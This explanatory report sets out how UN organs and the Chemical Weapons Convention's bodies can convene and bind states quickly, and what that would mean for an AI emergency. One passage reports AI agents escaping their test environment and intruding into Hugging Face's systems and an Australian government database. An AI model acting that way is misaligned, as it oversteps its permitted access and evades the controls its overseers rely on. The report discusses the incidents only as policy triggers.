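# What extraordinary sessions can legally decide quickly in international regimes

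## How an international body comes to bind its member states

Treaties that set up a standing body usually schedule its meetings every year or every few years. An extraordinary session, also known as a special or emergency session, is a meeting outside that schedule. Member states ask for one when an accident, an outbreak or a new danger needs attention before the next regular meeting, and some bodies can meet within days. Proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence would also need a way to meet quickly, since the technology can change a good deal between yearly conferences. Whether a quick meeting helps depends on what the attending states may lawfully decide.

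Meeting early does not give a body new powers, so an assembly that can only make recommendations in its ordinary session can only make recommendations in an emergency one. The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts who work for the UN General Assembly, reached a general conclusion about conferences of parties, the meetings at which the states that have joined a treaty review and steer it. It concluded that the legal effect of a conference decision "depends primarily on the treaty and any applicable rules of procedure" (annex to the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties*, 2018).

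An extraordinary session may have fewer powers than an ordinary one. Article 17 of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), as quoted in the International Court of Justice's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, lets the conference of the parties adopt protocols "at any ordinary session". On a natural reading, this excludes extraordinary sessions, so states meeting in an emergency could discuss a protocol but would have to wait for an ordinary session to adopt it. Rules of procedure usually add further limits by setting how much notice the parties must receive and which items the agenda may include. A session called to address one danger cannot ordinarily take up another.

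### What a session can produce

The most powerful outcome is a binding decision, which member states must carry out without giving further consent. The UN Security Council makes such decisions when it orders sanctions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, and they bind even member states that had no vote on them.

States are free not to follow a recommendation. The International Whaling Commission, which regulates whaling under a 1946 convention, may make recommendations to governments on anything to do with whales. These take the form of resolutions and are not binding, as the International Court of Justice noted in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014).

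Nearly every body can also take internal decisions about its own budget, staff and subsidiary organs. The conference of the Arms Trade Treaty, for instance, decides the tasks and budget of the treaty's secretariat. Such decisions take effect at once but put hardly any new duties on member states. They can still matter in an emergency, because they can send money or give a secretariat a mandate to gather facts before the slower instruments take effect.

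Tacit acceptance treats silence as consent, so a change takes effect on a set date unless enough states object first. The whaling convention uses a similar procedure. Its catch limits and closed seasons are in an annex, the Schedule, which the Commission can amend by three quarters of the votes cast. An amendment binds every party that does not object, whereas under some other treaties enough objections stop the change for everyone.

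An ordinary amendment changes the text of the treaty and needs ratification, a state's formal consent, which governments usually give only after approval at home. The UN Charter is the hardest to amend, because two thirds of the members must ratify the change, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. In *Are there Limits to the Dynamic Interpretation of the Constitution and Statutes*, a report for the Institute of International Law, an association of scholars and judges, Arsanjani thought an amendment affecting members' rights and obligations "extremely difficult if not impossible" to bring about.

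States can also use a session to adopt a new treaty. They adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission limits for developed countries, at a session under the UNFCCC, but the protocol has its own conditions for joining and for entry into force. The Paris Agreement came from negotiations that the conference of parties launched by a decision in December 2011, and it is not a protocol under Article 17 of the UNFCCC. In both cases adoption settled only the wording, and each state still had to decide whether to join.

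### Why a state can lose a vote and still owe the duty

International law starts from consent. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the general code on how states make and change treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's agreement (Article 34). A founding treaty can let a majority impose duties on a dissenting member without breaching this principle, because the member accepted the voting clause when it ratified the treaty. Article 26 of the Convention obliges the member to perform the whole treaty in good faith, which includes carrying out later majority decisions that stay within the power the clause confers.

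The effect of a two-thirds vote therefore depends on what the states have already agreed to. At a diplomatic conference, two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt the text of a new treaty (Article 9), but that vote does not bind any state, even those that voted in favour. If a body's founding treaty gives a two-thirds majority the power to decide, the vote also binds the remaining third, because every member accepted that clause years before. Urgency does not create this power where the treaty lacks such a clause.

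States rarely agree to be bound in ways they cannot foresee. The whaling convention lists the subjects that the Schedule may cover, such as protected species, open and closed waters, catch limits and gear, and it requires amendments to rest on scientific findings. It also lets a state avoid being bound by an amendment if it objects in time. Japan did this after the Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. It withdrew the objection in 1986 (under threat of American trade sanctions, Australia later asserted), and the moratorium took effect for Japan after the 1986–87 season. For about four years, a rule adopted by a three-quarters majority did not bind one of the states whose conduct it most concerned. An objection clause makes states more willing to accept majority voting, but it also allows the states that an emergency measure most needs to bind to exempt themselves.

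An international organisation's powers can grow without a formal treaty amendment, because its organs interpret the founding treaty in their daily work. Arsanjani found that these interpretations do not require unanimity. A reading that the members generally accept is authoritative even if some disagree, and some readings have amended treaties in all but name, with little effective outside control. But this growth depends on the members' acceptance, and Arsanjani also found that organisations are cautious with provisions that specifically limit their competence. Those are the provisions that members would most want to read broadly in an emergency session. A body with a vague mandate may therefore have much more room to extend its powers in a crisis than one whose treaty confines it to recommendations.

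### The default rules for changing a treaty

The Vienna Convention's rules on amendment apply when a treaty does not specify how it can be changed. Drafters can replace nearly all of these default rules with their own.

Under Article 39, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement. Under Article 40, whoever proposes an amendment to a treaty with many parties must notify all the contracting states, and each has a right to take part in deciding what to do about the proposal and in negotiating the result. The amendment binds only the states that join it, and the old text still governs their dealings with the states that do not. Unless it declares otherwise, a state that ratifies the treaty after the change becomes a party to the new text in its dealings with states that joined the amendment and to the old text in its dealings with the rest. An amendment meant to close a dangerous gap for everyone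 can therefore leave both versions in force, with the gap still open for the states that stayed out.

Article 41 lets two or more parties modify a treaty among themselves, which is faster than amending it for every party. They may do so if the treaty allows it, or if the treaty does not prohibit it and the change neither affects the other parties' rights and obligations nor defeats the purpose of the treaty as a whole. They must notify the other parties of their plan. This may be enough for an emergency that a few states could contain by themselves, since they would not have to wait for the other parties' parliaments to approve the change.

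Article 24 governs when a treaty enters into force and becomes binding. The treaty itself normally sets the date or the number of ratifications required. If it does not, and the states have not agreed otherwise, the treaty enters into force only once every negotiating state has consented to be bound, so any one of them can delay or block it.

Provisional application, under Article 25, is the main way to shorten the wait. States apply all or part of a treaty before it formally enters into force, either because the text provides for it or because the negotiating states have agreed to it in some other manner. Its weakness is that, unless the states have arranged otherwise, any of them can end provisional application for itself by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. States can also apply amendments provisionally, because Article 39 extends the rules on making treaties,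 including Article 25, to amending agreements.

Two lesser-known rules also affect speed. Under Article 12, a state can consent to be bound by signature alone if the treaty so provides or the negotiators so agreed. In principle, states could therefore negotiate, sign and take on a new duty on the same day, but they usually want, or are constitutionally required, to consult a parliament first. Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. This limited duty might stop a signatory from doing something irreversible before it ratifies, but it does not oblige the state to carry out the treaty.

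### When a conference interprets instead of amending

Some conference decisions are neither plain recommendations nor amendments, and lawyers disagree about their force. Under Article 31(3)(a) of the Vienna Convention, anyone who interprets a treaty must take account of "any subsequent agreement between the parties regarding the interpretation of the treaty". Suppose that a treaty obliges its parties to take "appropriate measures" against some hazard, and that all of them agree at a conference that these include a certain kind of inspection. A state that refuses the inspection will then find it much harder to argue that it is complying, even though nobody has amended the treaty and no parliament has voted. States meeting in an extraordinary session that has no power to bind may therefore be tempted to agree on an interpretation instead.

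Under the International Law Commission's Conclusion 11 (2018), a conference decision counts as a subsequent agreement in so far as it "expresses agreement in substance between the parties", whatever the form or procedure of its adoption. Adoption by consensus, which means that no delegation formally objects, is therefore not proof by itself, because a delegation may let a text pass that its government does not accept. In its commentary on a neighbouring conclusion, the Commission (2018) explained that there is no agreement for as long as the parties' positions conflict. It cited an arbitration over Germany's external debts, in which the tribunal refused to infer a shared understanding from letters between the agencies in charge because one of them, the Bank of England, had taken a different view. The agreement need not itself be legally binding, since it works by settling what an existing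 duty under the treaty means.

Other conclusions in the UN General Assembly annex set further limits. Under Conclusion 7, parties who agree on a reading are presumed to intend to interpret the treaty, not to amend it. The conclusion adds that states have not generally recognised amendment through later practice. A hurried session might well produce an agreement merely to stop applying the treaty for a time, or a stopgap practical arrangement, but Conclusion 6 excludes both because neither is a position on what the treaty means.

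In the 2014 *Whaling* case, the International Court of Justice considered the legal effect of such decisions. Japan had granted special permits to kill whales in the Antarctic under Article VIII of the whaling convention, which exempts whaling "for purposes of scientific research". Australia argued that the exemption covered lethal methods only where no others would do, and it cited resolutions of the Whaling Commission as subsequent agreements on the meaning of Article VIII. The Court rejected this argument. Many of the resolutions had passed without the support of some parties, notably Japan, so they could not show an agreement of the parties. The resolutions and guidelines adopted by consensus asked states only to consider whether non-lethal methods were feasible. The Court added that the parties' duty to cooperate with the Commission required them to give such recommendations due regard.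 On this reasoning, a non-binding resolution can oblige states to consider a recommendation without obliging them to follow it.

The climate opinion of 2025 gave conference decisions somewhat more weight. The Court held that they can have legal effects in two ways. First, they can create binding obligations "when the treaty so provides". The Court's example was Article 4(8) of the Paris Agreement, which requires states that communicate their climate plans to provide information in accordance with conference decisions. The treaty imposes the duty, and the conference fills in its content. Article 4(1)(a) of the UNFCCC seems to work similarly, since it requires national emission inventories that use methods the conference is to agree on. Second, conference decisions may count as subsequent agreements under Article 31(3)(a) of the Vienna Convention, again only so far as the parties agree in substance.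 The Court also said that decisions under the UNFCCC are intended to interpret or give substance to its obligations, "and not to abrogate or to modify them".

How far this applies outside climate law is still unsettled. *Conferences of the Parties beyond International Environmental Law* examines the treaties on tobacco control, cultural diversity, cluster munitions and corruption, and argues that their conferences develop the treaties' content by setting standards that states must meet to comply. The Institute of International Law's *Status and Functions of the Conferences or Meetings of Parties*, an August 2025 resolution on environmental treaties, says more cautiously that the legal effects of such decisions can be identified "only on a case-by-case ...". The cautious view seems safer for emergencies, because a state can resist a new reading just by stating its disagreement clearly at the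 session, and the state most likely to do so is the one whose conduct prompted the meeting. Such an objection does not have the same effect under a clause like Article 4(8), which commits the parties in advance to follow later decisions on a defined subject.

### Four stages from request to action

"How fast can the body meet?" is only one of the questions about speed. The time between a request for a session and a change in what people actually do has four stages, and each regime below is measured by them:

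1. Convening runs from the request to the opening of the session.
2. Adoption runs from the opening to the vote or the consensus.
3. Legal effect runs from adoption to the day on which states owe the duty.
4. Action under national law runs from that day until governments have put the duty into statutes, permits or orders.

The time it takes to create a binding duty depends on how quickly a session is convened, a decision is adopted and that decision takes legal effect. A treaty can be quick at one stage and very slow at another. Convening can stall while a request gathers support. The Arms Trade Treaty requires two thirds of its parties to back a state's request for an extraordinary meeting. *Article 20 proposal*, a draft convention text from the UN Environment Programme, would require only one third but allow six months to collect that support before any meeting begins.

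Bringing a decision into legal effect often takes longer than convening a session and adopting the text. States negotiated the Vienna Convention in two sessions, in the springs of 1968 and 1969, and adopted it on 22 May 1969, about fourteen months after the conference opened. It entered into force more than ten years later, on 27 January 1980. Opening the conference six months sooner, on a week's notice, would not have shortened the wait for ratifications. A Security Council order, by contrast, can take legal effect immediately, so the speed of convening becomes decisive.

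A government acts under national law after the international duty has begun, and it cannot use its own law to excuse a delay (Article 27). Delay still occurs because treaties of this kind bind states, while the people who run a whaling fleet or a laboratory answer to national law. For Japan's Antarctic whaling, the government issued permits each season to a research foundation, so a new international limit could reach the ships only through a change in those permits. Until a government makes such a change, the state may be in breach even though the company or institute inside its borders is acting lawfully.

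## The United Nations: Security Council orders and General Assembly emergency sessions

The fifteen members of the UN Security Council meet throughout the year, and when they agree, they can impose a duty on every UN member on the day of the vote. Any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block such an order. The General Assembly, in which all 193 UN members have a vote, can hold an emergency session within a day. No state has a veto there, but the Assembly can seldom do more than make recommendations.

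### How the Council gives an order

Article 28 of the UN Charter requires the Security Council to be able to "function continuously", so each member keeps a representative at UN headquarters at all times. Under the Council's rules of procedure, the president, a role that rotates monthly among the members, must call a meeting when any member asks for one. The secretariat normally sends out the agenda three days ahead, but in urgent circumstances it can send it with the notice of the meeting. The Council can therefore convene within hours.

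Agreement is harder to get. Article 27 requires nine votes for any decision, and a permanent member can defeat any non-procedural proposal by voting against it. The Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but the Council has long allowed proposals to pass when a permanent member abstains, and the International Court of Justice accepted that practice in 1971. A member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement under Chapter VI. This rule does not apply to Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto an order directed at its own conduct.

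To use Chapter VII, the Council first determines under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, none of which the Charter defines. The Council may then make recommendations or decide on measures.

Article 40 allows the Council to call on the parties to comply with provisional measures that keep the situation from getting worse, before it decides on further action. These measures are usually ceasefires. In Resolution 54 (1948), the Council found that the situation in Palestine threatened the peace and ordered a halt to the fighting, according to *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008), a study by Security Council Report, an independent research group in New York. In Resolution 1696, of July 2006, the Council relied on Article 40 to make it mandatory for Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, which the International Atomic Energy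 Agency had already asked it to do. The order required a state to stop a technical activity while inspectors examined it, and it is probably the nearest precedent for an order to pause the training of an AI system. Iran continued enriching uranium, and the Council imposed sanctions that December.

The Council imposes sanctions under Article 41, which covers measures short of armed force. Its examples include breaking off trade and diplomatic relations and interrupting "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". On its face, this wording is wide enough to include cutting a data centre off from foreign networks. The list is only illustrative, so the Council can take measures the article does not mention, such as setting up a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia under Chapter VII in 1993. The tribunal's judges upheld that decision when a defendant challenged it.

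Article 42 allows the Council to use force if sanctions have proved inadequate or would be. The drafters expected states to make troops available to it by special agreement, but no state has ever concluded one. The Council instead authorises willing states to use force, without obliging any state to do so.

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to "accept and carry out" Council decisions. Article 48 lets the Council choose whether all members or only some must act, and Article 103 gives Charter duties priority over duties under any other treaty. For example, Britain and the United States wanted Libya to surrender two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, but Libya argued that a 1971 convention on aviation safety allowed it to try them at home. In 1992, while the International Court of Justice was considering Libya's request for interim protection, the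 Council ordered Libya, in Resolution 748, to comply with the demands. The Court then refused the request because, on a preliminary view, the Council's order prevailed over the convention. A government therefore cannot use a trade or investment treaty as a reason to delay carrying out a Council order in an emergency.

The Charter also does not provide for a court to review an order before it takes effect. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, Belgium proposed letting a state ask for the International Court's opinion on whether a proposed Council decision was lawful. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China all spoke against this, according to Wolfrum's *Judicial Control of Security Council Decisions*, a draft report for the Institute of International Law. One argument at the conference was that review would give an aggressor more time. The Council can act quickly partly because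 the Charter's drafters deliberately left out this safeguard.

### Telling an order from an exhortation

Article 25 covers decisions, but a Council resolution usually contains other material too. The leading test for identifying decisions comes from the International Court of Justice's 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, which South Africa was still occupying after the UN had ended its mandate to govern it. In Resolution 276 (1970), the Council declared South Africa's presence illegal and called on states to avoid dealings with South Africa that were inconsistent with that finding. The Council did not invoke Chapter VII, and it later asked the Court what legal consequences followed for states.

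In paragraph 114 of its opinion, reproduced in Security Council Report's *In Hindsight*, the Court wrote that the language of a resolution "should be carefully analysed" before anyone concludes that it is binding. This analysis covers the resolution's terms, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions invoked and any other circumstances that help to show its legal consequences. Applying this test, the Court found the central paragraphs of Resolution 276 binding, although the resolution used the mild verb "calls upon" and did not refer to Chapter VII. Some members of the Council's sub-committee on Namibia continued to resist that conclusion.

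Governments and companies that must act immediately need to see their obligations in the text itself, because they don't have the months a court has to weigh all the circumstances. Security Council Report found that over the past few decades diplomats have tried to establish three markers for a binding text: a finding that the peace is under threat, the phrase "acting under Chapter VII", and the verb "decides" in each paragraph meant to bind. The Chapter VII phrase first appeared in a 1968 resolution on sanctions against the white minority government of Southern Rhodesia, as part of a compromise between rival drafts. Before then the Council had used the same powers without naming them.

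The markers have to be read paragraph by paragraph, because resolutions under Chapter VII usually contain some non-binding parts, as both of Security Council Report's studies found. In Resolution 1782 (2007), under Chapter VII, the Council "urges" the parties in Côte d'Ivoire to cooperate with its sanctions experts, wording that Security Council Report says cannot be read as an obligation. In Resolution 1803 (2008), the Council tightened binding sanctions on Iran but only called on states to inspect certain cargoes. Wolfrum presumes that Chapter VII texts are meant to bind, but he too makes the result depend on mandatory language. His presumption helps when a paragraph's verb is unclear, but it does not create an obligation where the Council only "urges" something.

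A quick vote often requires vague wording. Council members have at times accepted ambiguity, or left out a reference to Chapter VII, because they could not otherwise agree. They have also invoked Chapter VII symbolically. In Resolution 1679 (2006), on Sudan, the Council invoked it while making requests to the UN's own secretariat, although such requests never require it. A government therefore has to check whether a new Chapter VII resolution gives it a new duty.

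The Council's members can also agree on a presidential statement, which the president reads out on behalf of all of them, or a press statement. Both are weaker tools, and in practice the Council does not use either to bind states. They can still take a good deal of bargaining. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that members planned to adopt a presidential statement on terrorism in September 2026, their first on the subject in five years, after tense talks, including over its language on new technology.

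### Four days in August 1990

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The Council met before dawn in New York and adopted Resolution 660 the same day by fourteen votes to none, with Yemen not taking part. Citing Articles 39 and 40, the Council determined that there was a breach of the peace and demanded that Iraq immediately and unconditionally withdraw its forces to where they had been the day before. It also called on Iraq and Kuwait to begin negotiations. Within hours of the attack, Iraq therefore had a legal duty to withdraw, in addition to its existing duty under the Charter not to invade.

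When Iraq did not withdraw from Kuwait, the Council adopted Resolution 661 on 6 August by thirteen votes, with Cuba and Yemen abstaining. The resolution required all states to stop imports from Iraq and occupied Kuwait, stop nearly all sales to them, and withhold funds. Medical supplies were exempt, as was food in humanitarian circumstances. The Council told states to apply the ban regardless of earlier contracts or licences, and it set up a committee to monitor compliance. The resolution bound every UN member at once, including the two that had abstained and the great majority that had no seat on the Council.

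The European Community made the ban directly applicable to traders by a regulation of 8 August. In the Community, all four stages, from request to enforceable rules for companies, had taken six days. No treaty amendment could have been made nearly that quickly, but conditions were unusually good because one state had openly invaded another, the Cold War was ending, and no permanent member wanted to protect the invader.

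Although the Council issued the order quickly, Iraq remained in Kuwait through the autumn. In Resolution 678, of 29 November, the Council authorised states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not complied by 15 January 1991. Iraq left only after a military campaign.

The trade ban outlasted the occupation by twelve years. Resolution 661 had no end date, and in 1991 the Council tied sanctions relief to Iraq's disarmament. Ending the sanctions required a new decision, which any permanent member could veto. Most of the trade restrictions remained until the Council lifted them in May 2003, after the American-led invasion of Iraq. The veto therefore makes emergency measures hard to end as well as hard to adopt, unless the resolution sets an end date. After Resolution 661, the Council began to set end dates more often. For instance, it limited its May 2000 ban on arms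 sales to Ethiopia and Eritrea to twelve months.

### Resolution 1373 and lawmaking for every state

The orders of August 1990 concerned one invasion, but on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September, the Council used the same powers to set general rules. At a meeting of a few minutes, it unanimously adopted Resolution 1373, which named no country and had no end date. The resolution required all states to criminalize fundraising for terrorism, freeze the assets of people who commit or attempt terrorist acts, deny them safe haven and refrain from supporting them.

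Some of these duties came from a treaty that was not yet in force. The General Assembly had adopted a convention against the financing of terrorism in December 1999. The convention needed 22 ratifications, and by September 2001 only four states had joined. The Council took central provisions from it and made them binding on all UN members in one evening. In a separate paragraph, the Council only "calls upon" states to exchange information and to join the convention, so these steps are encouraged but not required.

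The main legal objection is that the Charter empowered the Council to deal with particular crises, not to legislate. Here fifteen governments made law for all the others without negotiating a treaty, and five of the fifteen could veto any rule that was inconvenient to them. Critics also objected that the Council had ordered states to punish terrorism without defining it, which left governments free to apply the word to their domestic opponents.

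Defenders of the resolution rely on the text of the Charter. Article 39 refers to "any threat to the peace" and lets the Council act to maintain peace as well as to restore it, and nothing in Article 41 requires the threat to come from one named state. UN members accepted these powers when they joined. All of the then 191 members also eventually reported to the committee that the Council had created to follow up the resolution, which supports this reading. The textual argument seems strong enough to show that the resolution is lawful. It does not fully answer the complaint about fairness, because states that have agreed to obey a body may still object to how much that body takes on.

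The dispute returned in 2004, when the Council prepared Resolution 1540, on keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups. This time the Council held a public debate before the vote. India warned that Council lawmaking could upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly. Security Council Report recounts that Brazil and Algeria doubted whether the draft needed Chapter VII, given members' duty under Article 25 to carry out Council decisions. Britain and the United States wanted the reference to Chapter VII to make clear that the new rules were binding. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously on 28 April, after months of negotiation. The wider consultation probably made the rules easier to accept, but it took time that the Council had not been willing to spend in 2001.

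Resolution 1373 also shows how the last stage, action under national law, can fail years later. Britain had imposed the asset freezes through government orders, without a full act of Parliament. In January 2010 its Supreme Court struck down one of these orders because the government had exceeded its powers under domestic law. Britain's duty to the UN did not change, but it briefly lacked the legal means to carry it out, and Parliament passed a temporary act within two weeks. According to Wolfrum, courts rarely judge a Council decision itself and usually review the national measures that carry it out. Such cases multiplied once the Council moved from sanctions on whole countries to sanctions on listed people and groups, who can go to court. National measures carrying out an international order to shut down an AI service would face the same kind of review, with a company as the claimant.

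### The General Assembly within twenty-four hours

The Assembly's emergency procedure dates from the Korean War. In the summer of 1950, the Council recommended military help for South Korea while the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. He returned in August and began to use the veto. The United States and its allies then turned to the Assembly, which adopted Resolution 377 A, known as "Uniting for Peace", on 3 November.

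The procedure applies when disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. The Assembly must then consider the matter at once. If it is not in session, a majority of UN members or the Council can request a session, and the Assembly can meet within twenty-four hours of the request. The Council now needs nine votes to make the request, and no permanent member can veto it because the decision is procedural.

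Once it meets, the Assembly can recommend collective measures, including armed force where there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Resolution 377 A could not empower it to order them, because the Charter gives the Assembly the power to discuss and recommend in matters of peace. Article 11 adds that any question on which "action" is necessary must go to the Council. In a 1962 opinion on UN expenses, the International Court of Justice read "action" as coercive or enforcement action. The Assembly can therefore still take many steps that rest on consent.

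The General Assembly used that leeway in its first emergency special session, during the Suez crisis of 1956. Israel attacked Egypt on 29 October. The next day, Britain and France vetoed Council resolutions on the attack, and they then attacked Egypt themselves. The Council referred the matter to the Assembly on 31 October. The Assembly met the next day, called for a ceasefire on 2 November, and on 5 November set up the command of a UN force to supervise it. Troops arrived in mid-November with Egypt's consent. The Assembly could not make any state send or receive soldiers, but it could create its own organ and let willing governments contribute. An emergency session on AI could similarly set up a team of investigators and send it to the state concerned, if that state let them in.

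### Ukraine, from referral to vote

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The next day it vetoed a Security Council draft resolution that deplored the invasion and demanded withdrawal. Eleven members voted for the draft, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. On 27 February the Council voted on whether to call an emergency special session of the General Assembly. Eleven members again voted in favour, Russia voted against and three abstained. Because a referral is procedural, Russia could not veto it, and the Council adopted Resolution 2623, its first such referral in forty years.

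The Assembly convened on 28 February and adopted Resolution ES-11/1 on 2 March by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. In it, the Assembly deplored Russia's aggression and demanded that Russia "immediately, completely and unconditionally" withdraw its forces. The wording is close to the Council's demand to Iraq in Resolution 660, but only the Council's demand created a new legal duty, because members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. The Charter's ban on the use of force already obliged Russia to withdraw. The Assembly's vote recorded how many governments took that view, and some of them cited it to support sanctions they adopted on their own authority.

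Five weeks later, the same emergency session suspended Russia's membership rights in the Human Rights Council, a 47-member UN body that reviews how states treat people, with immediate effect. The United States had proposed the suspension on 4 April, after reports of killings of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, and the Assembly approved it on 7 April by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions. Resolution 60/251 (2006), by which the Assembly created the Human Rights Council, allows two thirds of the members present and voting to suspend a state for gross and systematic violations of human rights. Abstentions do not count as votes under this rule, so 93 out of 117 was enough. Russia then announced that it was leaving the Human Rights Council.

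The suspension needed no ratification and no further consent from Russia, because the Assembly was running its own organ under a rule it had written sixteen years earlier. The Assembly could quickly withdraw a privilege, but the suspension imposed no duty concerning the war. The founders of an international AI body could similarly write in advance that a member that hides a serious incident loses its vote, or its access to shared technical help, by a decision that no single state can block.

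### Could the Council act on an AI incident today?

The Security Council could very probably treat an AI emergency as a threat to the peace, which Article 39 requires before it can order measures. Such a threat need not come from an army or even a state. In Resolution 2177 (2014), the Council determined that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa threatened international peace and security. It had already said the same of the spread of weapons of mass destruction in Resolution 1540, so an AI system that helped a terrorist group produce a pathogen would resemble threats the Council has already recognised. An AI-run cyberattack on another country's power grid would also fit fairly easily under the article, especially if the victim blamed a foreign government and was preparing to retaliate.

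Loss of human control is the less settled case. In July 2026 agents built by the American company OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the forensic record lists about 17,600 actions over five days. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government database of health statistics. That intrusion reached a foreign state, but a single such breach looks far from what the Council has treated as a threat to the peace. There would be a stronger case for treating repeated breaches that a company could not stop, or one that disabled essential services, as such a threat. *Aware but Unwired*, a study by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, lists what AI means for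 Article 39 among the questions the Council has left underdeveloped. It also notes that the Council was built to deal with identifiable actors, while responsibility for what an AI system does may be in dispute for weeks.

If the Council did find a threat, it could use Article 40 to require the state concerned to have a model switched off and its records preserved, and Article 41 to require other states to withhold computing power. The order would bind governments, but Security Council Report notes that it is uncertain whether the Council can bind private parties directly. The company would therefore normally have to stop only when its own government told it to. If that government had no legal power to halt a training run, the fourth stage could take longer than the other three together.

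Any permanent member could veto the order, and the largest AI developers are in two of those members' countries. When the Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* also quotes him telling members that he rejected any global "scheme of control". The United States would almost certainly veto an order against an American laboratory unless it had asked for the order itself.

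China sounded more open. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and for emergency response mechanisms, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that at a later debate he wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing technology, but opposed interference in states' internal affairs and warned against "overstretching the concept of national security". China might well support a general text and still veto an inspection of a Chinese developer.

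These speeches are weak evidence of how either state would vote after a catastrophe. The United States drafted Resolution 1373, which imposed duties on all states, within weeks of an attack on its own territory, and it could do the same after an AI-assisted attack. The permanent members can also settle a matter among themselves and then have the Council make it binding, as they did for Syria's chemical weapons in Resolution 2118 (2013). However, the Council was slow to act on the Covid-19 pandemic, even though the danger was shared. It did not adopt its first resolution on the pandemic until 1 July 2020, largely because China and the United States disagreed over whether a text mainly about ceasefires should mention the World Health Organization.

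The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and a second in December 2024, but the September briefing was its first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). France, which held the presidency, argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain and so belongs on the Council's agenda. Before the meeting, a European diplomat told Reuters that the key question was whether interacting algorithms could one day start a war, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*.

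Several speakers from outside government asked for systems that would help in an emergency. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, proposed a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted rapid reporting and secure channels for sharing information about vulnerabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Without such systems, the Council might not learn of an incident in time to use its power to meet within hours.

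The Council held more meetings but does not appear to have adopted any binding measure on AI by late November. Latvia, which held the presidency that month, announced an informal expert group on emerging threats, set up with Greece. Its ambassador said that the Council did not intend to write global rules for AI and that this remained the General Assembly's task, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. At the Council's open debate on 24 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

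If a veto stopped the Council after an AI incident, nine of its members could send the matter to the Assembly under Uniting for Peace. Even without a referral, a standing rule in place since April 2022 requires the Assembly to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate the situation. But a recommendation on peace and security needs two thirds of the votes cast, and states are divided on AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 an Assembly committee approved a non-binding draft on the UN's role in discussing civilian uses of AI by 79 votes to 57, or 58 per cent of the votes cast, over objections from the United States and the European Union.

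## The Chemical Weapons Convention: what its Executive Council and special sessions can decide

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they have. Its 193 members run it through the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Every member has a vote in the Conference of the States Parties, which normally meets once a year. The Conference elects 41 members to an Executive Council, which meets as often as its work requires. A Technical Secretariat, led by a Director-General, employs the inspectors.

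No state has a veto in either body. According to the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2021), the drafters chose majority voting in the Council so that it could respond effectively when a member broke the rules. Only a few of the Council's measures are binding at once, though some accounts treat them as if they generally were.

### What the Executive Council can require

Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council decides matters of substance by two thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. When the Council doubts that a state is complying, it must consult that state and may request it to redress the situation by a set date. If the Council wants to go further, it can inform all member states, bring the matter to the Conference or recommend measures to it. The Council must take cases of "particular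 gravity and urgency" directly to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, but it cannot make either of them act.

A request from the Council does not by itself create a duty to obey, even if the Council uses a stronger verb such as "demands". However, the Council usually asks for something that the Convention already requires. A state with a hidden stockpile, for example, has had a duty to declare it since joining. The request adds a deadline, and if the state misses it, the Conference may suspend some of the state's rights. This works well when a state has broken an existing rule, but it would not help against a new danger that the Convention did not cover.

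Some of the Council's other powers do have immediate legal effect:

- The Council can give instructions to the Secretariat, which must carry out the functions that the Council or the Conference delegates to it.
- When a member asks the Council to obtain an explanation from another member, the Council must pass on the question within 24 hours, and the other state must answer within ten days. The treaty imposes this duty, so the Council does not need to vote.
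- Article IV of the Convention lets the Council determine the order in which a state that joined late must destroy its weapons, and how inspectors will verify the destruction.
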